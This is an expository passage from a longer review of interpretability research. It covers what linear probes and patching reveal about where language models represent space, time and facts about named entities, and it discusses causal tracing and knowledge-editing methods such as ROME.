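"Language Models Represent Space and Time" uses six sets of names with a known place or date, and runs them through three Llama 2 models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and six Pythia models. At each layer, it takes the state at the last token of the name and fits a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It scores the regression by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. R² is 1 if every prediction is correct and 0 if every prediction is the average.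 The scores below are from 60% of the way through each model, which is about layer 19 of 32 in the smallest Llama 2 model.

| Names | Number | Probe predicts | R², Llama 2 7B | R², Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude, longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | Latitude, longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude, longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
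| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The New York scores are low because most of the places are obscure. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly helped. It raised the 70B model's score for places worldwide from 0.911 to 0.926 and lowered its score for New York. So the model's representation of what the probes read is roughly linear.

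Gurnee and Tegmark also put various prompts in front of the names. Asking for a place's latitude and longitude made little or no difference to how well the probe could read them. The model seems to write a place's location into the stream whether or not the task calls for it, so this entity feature doesn't depend much on any task feature. Surprisingly, putting ten random tokens in front of the name made the probe much worse. Writing the name in capitals also made it somewhat worse, probably because the name is then harder to assemble from its tokens.

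A probe can predict latitude well even if the model represents only which country a place is in. If the model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Brazil" and so on, the probe can multiply each by that country's latitude and add them up, which places every city near the center of its country. The geography would then come from the probe's training labels. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of the probe's training data and checked where the probe put that country's places. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, the average was 0.071 normally and 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call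 this weak evidence for a real coordinate system and note that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, with borders that don't follow countries, could produce the same result.

### Other features peak elsewhere

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested a much wider set of properties by scoring every layer's states on 32 standard text-embedding tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping similar ones. They used Pythia, Llama 3, BERT (an older model that reads text in both directions) and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. Picking the highest-scoring of a few dozen layers will produce a small advantage by luck alone, but luck can't easily explain a gap of 16%. Comparing the middle with the end is mostly evidence that scores fall after the middle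 layers, rather than that they rise before them. The last layers have to predict the next token, which seems to make more general information about the text harder to use.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025; earlier titled *Echoes of BERT*) covers two much narrower properties. One is the lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. The other is inflection, the grammatical form that "walked" shares with "jumped". Li and Subramani probed every layer of 25 models, covering six languages. In English models, a linear probe identified the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers, and accuracy fell in deeper layers. The fall was steepest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. Inflection stayed linearly readable at every layer, with an accuracy of around 0.9 to 1.0 in English and slightly less in Turkish.

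A word's lemma is easiest to read near the input, as one would expect if the model gradually discards information about the exact word, and inflection is useful to a model at every depth. Neither property peaks in the middle layers, so the mid-depth peak found for some features doesn't show that representations in general improve up to the middle and then decay.

The two papers also bear on a popular explanation for the peak, which is that middle layers compress the text to its essentials. Skean and colleagues measure compression with an entropy. They take the states of all tokens in a prompt, compute how the total variation divides among independent directions, as shares $p_i$, and calculate

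$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy *S* is 0 if all the states lie along one direction and log 10, or about 2.3, if they spread equally over ten. In models trained to predict the next token, *S* dips sharply at mid-depth, which Skean and colleagues read as a balance between keeping information and discarding noise. Li and Subramani found a similar collapse in the middle of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, but it coincided with a few dimensions reaching very large values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. One such dimension can account for nearly all the variation and push *S* towards 0 even if every other direction still carries the same information. Inflection also remained readable in those layers, so the dip may have little to do with condensing the text's information.

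### Why a curve can rise

A feature can become readable without any new information. The standard example is exclusive or. Suppose the state at some token holds two bits, *a* and *b*, with all four combinations equally common, and the probe's job is to say whether they differ. A linear probe computes $w_1a + w_2b + k$ and answers "differ" if the result is above a threshold. Its values for (0,0) and (1,1), the cases where the bits agree, add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2k$. So do its values for (0,1) and (1,0). It therefore can't put the first two below the threshold and the other two above it. Ordinary training finds nothing useful to do, sets both weights to zero and leaves the probe at 50%. (A line drawn by hand can get three of the four cases right, but never all four.)

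Now let an MLP add one more number to the state:

$$m = \max(0,\, a + b - 1)$$

The value $m$ is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The sum $a + b - 2m$ is 1 exactly when the bits differ, so a linear probe on the new state scores 100%. The model computed $m$ from $a$ and $b$, so the state contains no more information than before. The model may use $m$ only to represent whether both bits are 1, in which case the probe's success is a by-product. A layer of randomly chosen neurons would often also let a linear probe detect whether the bits differ.

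Things are different if *a* starts out at an earlier token. The state at the later token then contains only *b*, and no probe can do better than 50%, however powerful it is. Attention has to bring *a* over first, which does add information at that position. A nonlinear probe, one that could compute *m* for itself, would tell the two kinds of change apart:

| State at the later token | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
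|---|---|---|
| Only *b* | 50% | 50% |
| *a* and *b*, after attention | 50% | 100% |
| *a*, *b* and *m*, after the MLP | 100% | 100% |

WiC is a question of this type because the answer depends on whether two meanings differ. If the probe received the two states of "bank" side by side, each from a separate run, it would have to solve the exclusive-or problem itself. If the model read both sentences in one run, attention could carry information from the first "bank" to the second, and the model could make the comparison. Lad and colleagues describe the probe's input only as the hidden state of the target word in context, so either setup is possible. In both cases, the comparison between meanings is easiest to read at the peak, and each meaning on its own could be readable earlier.

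For names, most of the rise in the first layers might simply come from the pieces of the name arriving at its last token. In Pythia's vocabulary, 97% of Gurnee and Tegmark's names of places and historical figures take up more than one token. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, checked how much this explains. The study reran the probes on those two datasets with a starting point that Gurnee and Tegmark had left out, the token vectors before any layer has run, and with GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014 that record which words occur near which. A GloVe vector is the same in every sentence and involves no layers at all. For Llama 2 7B, the scores were:

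| What the probe reads | R², latitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the name, before layer 1 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Average over all the name's tokens, before layer 1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GloVe, averaged over the words of the name | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| State at layer 24 of 32 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The correct country or century and nothing else | 0.96 | 1.00 |

About half the variation in latitude is readable before the first layer, because place names contain words and word fragments typical of a language or region, which allow a rough guess. Averaging over all the tokens closes nearly half the gap to layer 24 for year of death, but only about a tenth of it for latitude. (Averaging loses the order of the tokens, so it may understate what they contain.) Most of the improvement for places must therefore come from what the layers do with the name after combining its tokens.

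The layers mostly add information about which country a place is in. A predictor that knows only the country would score 0.96, and within countries the predictions stay poor even at layer 24, where the correlation between predicted and true latitude is 0.35. When Barenholtz removed everything in the states that a linear map could predict from the country, the probe's R² for places fell to almost zero, although a new probe could still put places within a country in roughly the right order. When a whole continent was missing from the training data, every representation did worse than guessing the average location. Gurnee and Tegmark's suspicion about country features was largely right. This weakens the claim that the model has a map of the world, but being in France is as good an entity feature as a latitude, and the layers make a place's country much easier to read.

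Probe scores alone can't show how much of the rising curve comes from identifying the entity and how much comes from refining facts about an entity the model has already identified. Barenholtz also used vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article one fixed vector based on the words around links to it. Each vector belongs to a particular person or place, so there is no ambiguity about which Washington a name refers to. For names that have one, these vectors reached 0.79 for latitude and 0.80 for year of death, against 0.89 and 0.82 for Llama 2 7B. Once the right entity is known, simple word associations can supply most of the information needed for these predictions. A good part of the rise could therefore come from identifying the entity, which Lad and colleagues assign mainly to detokenization.

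### What control tasks correct

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang's control task, which uses random labels, is meant to detect this. Li and Subramani's version gives each distinct word form a fixed random label, so "walked" might always belong to class 7.

For inflection, selectivity (the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's) was between 0.4 and 0.6 across models and languages. If the real probe gets 95% right and the control probe 45%, memorising can't explain most of the result. For lemmas, selectivity stayed close to zero at every depth, even in early layers where accuracy was almost perfect. A probe that can recognise "walked" as a particular word can memorise that its lemma is "walk", and could memorise an arbitrary label such as "class 7" just as easily. The high accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model groups "walk" with "walked", though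 the model may still do so. Li and Subramani also point out that there are far more lemmas than inflections, so the two tasks differ in difficulty.

Nonlinear probes were less selective than linear ones on average, even for lemmas, where they were slightly more accurate. They used some of their extra capacity to memorise. The comparison in the exclusive-or table therefore applies less well to real words, because a nonlinear probe may succeed on them even if the layer doesn't encode the information in a general form.

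Control tasks don't correct for easy cues in the input. A probe that places Lyon in France because Lyon's vector resembles those of other French words would pass the control task, since it isn't memorising. Correcting for such cues requires a comparison like the one with GloVe. Lad and colleagues describe neither kind of check for the WiC probe, so part of its accuracy may come from the probe itself or from easy cues, though it is harder to see why either would make accuracy peak in the middle layers.

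### Readable and used

None of these checks shows whether the model uses the feature. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons with weights along the directions their probes had found, and several individually tracked location or date. One, in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Next-token training produced these neurons without a probe, which makes it more likely that the model uses the feature. Li and Subramani changed the states themselves, adding the average difference between "-ing" and "-ed" forms to a word such as "jumped". This flipped the inflection in most models, as judged by their own probe. The test therefore shows that the change moved the state across the probe's dividing line, but not that the model would have written "jumping".

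*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) compared where probes can read a property with where injecting it affects a later layer, for a property that a model has to infer over many turns of conversation. The corpus, ExpertCollab, consists of dialogues about planning research, in which models play people at four levels of expertise. Probes read the partner's expertise best in early layers, and their accuracy fell to near chance before the middle of the network. The researchers then took the difference between levels of expertise, injected it at various depths by patching, and measured how far a fixed readout at a late layer moved. The readout barely moved when they injected the difference at the layer where the probe did best, but past the midpoint it moved by almost the full difference, more than ten times as far.

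A random control matched for content and a second method that uses no probe agreed on where the transition lies. A control attribute fixed from the outset stayed readable at every depth, so a general loss of readable information doesn't explain why expertise fades early. The experiment covers one model and artificial conversations, and the paper presents it as an initial demonstration. The outcome was measured inside the network, so it doesn't show how the replies would have changed. A late injection also has an advantage because fewer layers remain to weaken it. Still, this feature peaks early, and a linear probe can barely detect it by the depth at which the feature-stage hypothesis predicts it should be clearest.

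Other interventions seem to show the reverse, with early layers mattering and late ones not. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (28 or 32 layers) calendar problems such as "Two months from January is". At each layer, they added a vector to the state at "January" that was meant to turn it into another month. The vector was the average state for the new month minus the average for January. They measured how much the logits shifted from the old answer towards the new one. Adding the vector worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. A similar change at the last token, aimed directly at a different answer, worked mainly in the last third. The switch between the two positions was sharp and also appeared in problems about weekdays and clock times.

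The two results are compatible if we account for token positions. Attention has to carry the month from its own token to the end of the prompt. Changing the month at its own token affects the answer only until this has happened. At the last token, a patch can't redirect the answer until one has begun to form. So even for a single prompt, the model doesn't use the feature at just one layer, and a probe at the name and a patch at the end of the prompt can give quite different depths. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* reports a similar turning point across Llama models, after which patching largely stops affecting the answer.

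A feature may remain readable in layers where it no longer affects the output. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that late layers still arranged their states by magnitude, but patching along the magnitude direction affected the model's size comparisons only in early layers. The paper notes that patching along one direction would miss a late layer that uses magnitude in a nonlinear way or spreads it over several directions. A feature may also affect the output where a probe can barely read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the states at the objects influenced the model's count, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. By the final layers, the count was easy to read from these states, but they no longer influenced the model's answer.

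The layers where a probe best reads a feature are sometimes also those where patching has the most effect. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of how gender-associated language in a prompt affects a 28-layer model, found that a probe for such language did best at layer 5 and that patching had its largest effects in layers 0 to 7. But the agreement is loose, because patching made a large difference at almost every layer. The average shift in the output, measured by KL divergence, peaked at 6.6 and was still 5.4 at layer 22. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a direction that a truth probe had found at layer 20 changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The study also decomposed the model's states into 16,384 features. Removing the 16 that most resembled the direction had about a third of the effect of removing the direction itself, while removing 16 that both resembled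 it and strongly influenced the output had two-thirds. The model does use something along the probe's direction, but the parts that the probe weights most heavily aren't necessarily the ones that most affect the output.

Fine-tuning can change whether a model uses a feature without changing the feature itself. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether two models, Apertus and OLMo 2, could tell if a person or an AI had written a text, before and after fine-tuning on example answers. Apertus could tell to some extent before fine-tuning, with a sensitivity score of 0.43, but was at chance afterwards. Replacing the fine-tuned model's states at the text tokens with the original model's, at layers 8 and 16, didn't help, but replacing its states at the question tokens restored the score to 0.41. Evidently, the text tokens still carried good enough information, and fine-tuning had changed how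 the model retrieved it at the question tokens.

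## How a name acquires its facts

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J both continue the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Neither "Beats" nor "Music" suggests a technology company on its own, so a model first has to treat the two as one name. It then has to retrieve facts about the streaming service, select the one about its owner and bring it to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues followed about 1,200 such prompts through each model. They use the term "subject enrichment" for the build-up of facts at the name, and Hochman and colleagues list several later studies that describe factual recall in the same terms.

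### Joining the tokens

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole to study how models join tokens. For example, Llama 2 7B has a single token for "poor", but they gave it the word as "po" and "or". If the model joins the pieces, its state at "or" should end up close to its state for the whole word. They measured this closeness as the cosine similarity of the two states just before the last layer. Some splits work much better than others. "Po" and "or" reach a similarity of 0.91 with "poor", while "err" and "or" reach only 0.48 with "error". When a split fails, the model often treats the last piece as the start of a new word. After "advance" and "d", its top continuations included "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet".

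Because "po-or" and "err-or" end in the same piece, any difference between them at "or" must come from the first piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and measured how far the final state moved towards that of "poor". The attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0) moved it 53% of the way, more than any other single component. They then used pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo-lder", which works, and "fo-od", which doesn't. For these pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 moved the state only 1% of the way, while copying the MLP output of the same layer moved it 53%. So the attention sublayer brings over information about the preceding piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. For ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat",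 copying the attention output had about an eighth of the effect.

All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested divide the work between attention and MLPs in this way, but the number of layers it takes varies. The table gives the first layer at which copying the whole state at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Layers | Position encoding | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
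|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | Rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | Rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | Learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The split follows how a model represents word order. GPT-2 and OPT learn a vector for each absolute position and add it to the token's vector. Rotary encoding builds the distance between two tokens into the attention computation. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding makes it easier for an attention head to find the previous token, though they haven't tested this explanation. Their method requires a single-token version of each word for comparison. Names like "Beats Music" have none, so it remains open whether models join the tokens of such names in the same way.

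There is some evidence about names in GPT-2's weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first attention sublayer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, without running the model on any text. An attention head decides how much token *i* takes from token *j* by computing a score. Kamoda and colleagues expanded the score into six terms, one of which depends on position only through the rescaling in its denominator:

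$$T^{ee}_{i,j} = \frac{e_i\, W^{QK}\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the vectors of the two tokens, $W^{QK}$ is a matrix made from the head's weights, and the $\sigma$s come from LayerNorm. With "Jackson" as the current token, they computed this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" scored highest. Across the vocabulary, head 7 was also the best at giving high scores to tokens that often come just before the current one in web text. Other terms, which depend only on position, favour nearby tokens. Together, the two kinds of term direct the head to a token that is both close and likely to precede the current one.

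This explains how the model can combine "Peter" and "Jackson", but the same head would combine "Michael" and "Jackson" in much the same way. Later computation has to produce a different result for each pair so that the model can retrieve facts about a film director rather than a singer. Kamoda and colleagues also do not explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words.

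### Blocking the path from the name to the answer

Once the model has joined the name's tokens, the facts about the name have to reach the last token, "by", where the model makes its prediction. Only attention can carry them there, so Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, a method they call attention knockout. Attention weights come from a softmax over scores, so setting the score between two positions to −∞ makes the weight between them zero.

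Geva and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It has 21,919 records, each with a fact, a false alternative, rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects. Geva and colleagues kept only the facts that the model completed correctly, which left 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They blocked a window of nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model. They blocked several layers at once because, if only one were blocked, the information could cross in the layer before or after it.

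In the middle to upper layers, blocking the last token from attending to the name cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other tokens, such as "is owned", cut the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the last token receives information about the relation first and about the name later.

Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to names. GPT-2 and GPT-J depend heavily on the first position in a prompt, whichever token is there, and many prompts start with the name. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first position intact, the largest drop was 40%. They also tested the name's tokens separately in GPT-2 XL. The prediction was usually preserved if the model could still attend to the name's last token, but otherwise its probability typically fell by 50–100%. This fits the idea that the model collects information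 about Beats Music at the token "Music".

### What builds up at the name

To measure how much the model has collected, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the state at the last token of the name and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They compared these with a list of words that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject, leaving out common words and very short fragments. For GPT-2 XL, the list had about 1,150 tokens per subject. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 that appear on it:

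$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50} \cap A_s|}{50}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the set of top-ranked tokens and $A_s$ is the list for subject *s*. If 20 of the 50 tokens for "Beats Music" are on its list, the rate is 40%.

At the last token of the name, the rate rose throughout the layers and approached 50% in both models. From the middle layers on, it was much higher there than at the first token of the name, the token after the name or the end of the prompt. Before the first layer, the average of the name's token vectors gave a rate of only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL were still vague and included "Jr", "senior" and "era". By layer 35 they included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

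To find the source of these words, Geva and colleagues set the output of ten consecutive MLP sublayers to zero at the last token of the name, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing early MLPs reduced the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention sublayers reduced it by less than 30%. They also examined individual neurons in the first 20 layers. One of the neurons that contributed most at "Beats Music" is in layer 20 and promotes "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "Technology". So at least some of the information about the owner may enter the stream at the name, well before the model uses it at the end of the prompt.

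The attributes rate is measured with the logit lens, which works poorly on early layers, so the rate could rise partly because later states are easier to read through the lens. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to explain the whole trend, since the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate. Their argument is limited because the lens can't distinguish a new fact from an old one that a late layer has rewritten in a form closer to the output vocabulary. The zeroing result is stronger on this point because it compares two measurements at layer 40, so changes in the lens's accuracy with depth can't explain the difference between them.

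The role of the early MLPs is less clear. GPT-2 XL doesn't finish joining a three-piece word until layer 14 by Busigin and Pinter's measure, and MLPs do part of the joining. Zeroing ten early MLPs could therefore prevent the model from identifying Beats Music, and it then couldn't retrieve facts about the service from any layer. Zeroing early attention should also interfere with joining, yet it did much less damage. Attention in later layers may have compensated, or the last token alone may bring up many of the words on the list. For example, "Music" might bring up words about music even if the model hasn't identified the service.

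The rate also counts associations that are not facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A high rate is good evidence that the state contains the right topic, but weaker evidence that it contains the particular fact the prompt requires.

### Picking out the owner

Attention takes one of the many attributes in the name's state, such as "Apple", and moves it to the top of the ranking at the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues applied the lens to what each attention sublayer adds at the last token, and counted an extraction event whenever the top-ranked token was the model's eventual answer. At least one such event occurred for 68% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 77% in GPT-J, mostly in the upper layers, compared with 31% and 41% for MLP sublayers. In the name's state at the same point, the answer ranked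 only about 1,000th on average, so attention does more than copy the most prominent fact.

The model uses the relation to select the right fact about the name. A gradient-based analysis of "Beats Music is owned by", which estimates how much each position matters to the answer at each layer, suggests that "owned" matters only in the first few layers. After that, the last token seems to contain the information the model needs from "owned". The name's tokens continue to matter until much later. According to Geva and colleagues, early MLPs enrich the name with many facts while the relation reaches the last token, and attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the right fact from the name.

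In a test of whether extraction depends on enrichment, giving later attention sublayers an early version of the name's state lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same with the other tokens had a weaker effect, so those tokens seem to be ready much earlier. But the largest single improvement at every position came from the first layer. Evidently, the name's state contains much of what attention needs long before the attributes rate levels off, if it does.

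Some facts may not come from MLPs. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39% of those in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights link a token of the name to the answer. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Apple". For a subject such as "iPod Classic", that head could supply the manufacturer even if no MLP had added it to the name. The finding is approximate because the analysis applies the head's weights to raw token vectors instead of the states the head receives. Still, it means that a correct answer doesn't prove that the name's representation already contained the fact.

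This complicates the timing that Lad and colleagues propose for feature engineering. The build-up of information at the name fits their description of the stage well. But it starts in layers where GPT-2 XL may still be combining the name's tokens, and some of the fact-specific processing happens in the upper layers, where their scheme would place prediction.

### Corrupting the name and restoring it

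A year earlier, Meng and colleagues had found a similar site using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject's name with random noise instead of replacing it with another name. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, adding noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle" makes the model less likely to answer "Seattle". The experimenter then repeats the run with the same noise, but restores one state to its value from the run without noise and lets the model compute everything after it as usual.

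The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the correct answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the name's last token in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points, almost half the loss. At this token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. States near the end of the prompt in late layers also had a large effect, which is expected because they are so close to the output.

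To see which layers' computations produce this effect, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while higher states kept most of theirs. A clean early state therefore helps because later MLPs process it, and the higher states already contain the results of that processing. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this difference between low and high layers.

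From this they concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject. Geva and colleagues instead emphasise early MLPs, and say that facts are spread across those as well. They differ partly in what they call the layers, since layer 15 is less than a third of the way through GPT-2 XL. The experiments also measure different things. Causal tracing tests which restored states bring back one particular answer, while the zeroing experiment tests which layers the model needs to produce a whole set of related words. Removing the early layers can prevent later ones from retrieving anything, even if the later ones store the fact.

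Tracing individual sublayers can also miss facts that several layers supply together. Experimenters usually restore a group of adjacent layers at once, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues describe in a study discussed below. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared single layers with groups in a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. No single MLP had an indirect effect above about 0.03. Restoring the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 together gave 0.78, and adding the attention sublayer of layer 0 raised this to 0.94. At least in that model, a sharp peak for a group of layers doesn't mean that any one of them holds the fact.

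The role of attention also differs between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models and reported four of them in detail. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLPs had the largest effect at the last token of the name. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, each with 28 layers, restoring early attention had the largest effect. They conclude that Qwen-based models store facts in early attention. A follow-up test conflicted with this conclusion, because re-corrupting these attention outputs hardly reduced the effect. They attribute the conflict to a weakness in the test, and found more support for their conclusion when they zeroed five consecutive sublayers at a time.

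Another explanation is that early attention restores the name. The noise corrupts all of the name's tokens, so a clean attention output at the last token can bring back information about the earlier ones, which later MLPs can then use to retrieve the fact. The diffusion model's results fit this explanation, since early attention adds something there but does little alone. But it doesn't explain why Llama differs from Qwen, since early attention also joins tokens in at least Llama 2 7B. Either way, the finding that early MLPs supply the facts comes from some model families and may not hold for all.

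### Editing a fact where tracing doesn't find it

If a few MLPs store the fact that Beats Music belongs to Apple, changing their weights should change the answer. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method they call ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activity at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over texts with different beginnings. The value $v_*$ is an output vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model give a new answer. ROME then changes the matrix to

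$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix *C* records which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change from affecting other keys more than necessary.

On 7,500 CounterFact records, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one nearly every time, and on 96% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. On average, edits carried over to rephrased prompts best when Meng and colleagues made them at the last token of the name, around layer 18, close to the place that causal tracing had found. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

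Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this agreement holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and edited each at nine layers. ROME usually edits layer 6 of this model, but many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20. Editing layer 6 did not work better for facts that traced there, though it should if tracing shows where a fact is. The correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

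The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little for other measures of success, such as the response to rephrased prompts, and for other editing methods. Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing, in which they trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the name. Tracing predicted success slightly better on this task, but explained only another 3% of the variation.

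Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others contribute, because information builds up gradually in the stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They call this surprising, since later layers depend on what earlier ones give them and rearranging layers can damage a model badly. The results of Lad and colleagues make it somewhat less surprising, because swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of a model did little harm. But moving a fact from layer 6 to layer 21 is a much larger change than such a swap. In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing still shows which states carry a fact, but that is a separate question from where an edit can change it.

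An edit may also succeed by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when an experimenter patches a single direction of a state. Suppose one direction differs between two prompts but has no effect on later layers, while a second direction could change the answer but is 0 for both prompts. Write the values along the two as (4, 0) for prompt A and (0, 0) for prompt B. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal between them, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The values of A and B along *v* are $4/\sqrt{2}$ and 0, so B becomes

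$$(0,0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2,2)$$

The patch has moved the second direction from 0 to 2, which may change the answer even though neither prompt used that direction. Because the patch created this effect, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model represents the difference between A and B there. Makelov and colleagues show that such patches correspond approximately to rank-one edits like those of ROME. An edit can therefore work in an MLP that never stored the fact, which would explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found.

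Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raise a broader objection. They searched for the best edit at a given location and found that the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. In their view, a successful edit is little or no evidence that the model encodes the behaviour at that location. This weakens ROME's apparent support for mid-layer storage but does not affect the tracing and knockout results.

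Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that the location does matter if an edit must do more than change the answer. They tested Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on facts about which sport an athlete plays. They trained a probe for the sport at each layer, rather than tracing effects on the output, and found the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly, which is where subject enrichment should occur. They then taught the model false sports for 16 or 64 athletes by training only the MLPs in those layers, and compared this with training the components that causal tracing identified.

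Both kinds of edit changed the answer to the original prompt, but only the edit to the enrichment layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. On these, it produced the new answer more often than the other methods did, by more than 40 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes to test whether the facts about the other half would come back. Up to 63% of those facts came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the enrichment layers. After the tracing-based edits, a probe in the early layers could still recover the true sport almost perfectly, so the model had kept the fact at the name and learned to give a different answer later in its computation.

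These experiments connect a rising probe curve to what the model does, which probes alone can't do. If the layers where the sport becomes readable only made it easier for a probe to find, we wouldn't expect edits there to hold up better or to work across question formats. Guo and colleagues also edited randomly chosen MLPs with the same number of parameters, and these edits were less robust, so the objection from Wang and Veitch has less force here. However, the clearest results come from a narrow set of facts with only three possible answers, and most methods did about equally well when the task was to change the sport of every player of one sport at once. The answers in CounterFact are too varied to find the layers with probes, so Guo and colleagues looked instead for MLPs that affect the answer through the components that extract it. Edits to those MLPs again carried over best to multiple-choice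 questions.

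## How many layers one fact needs

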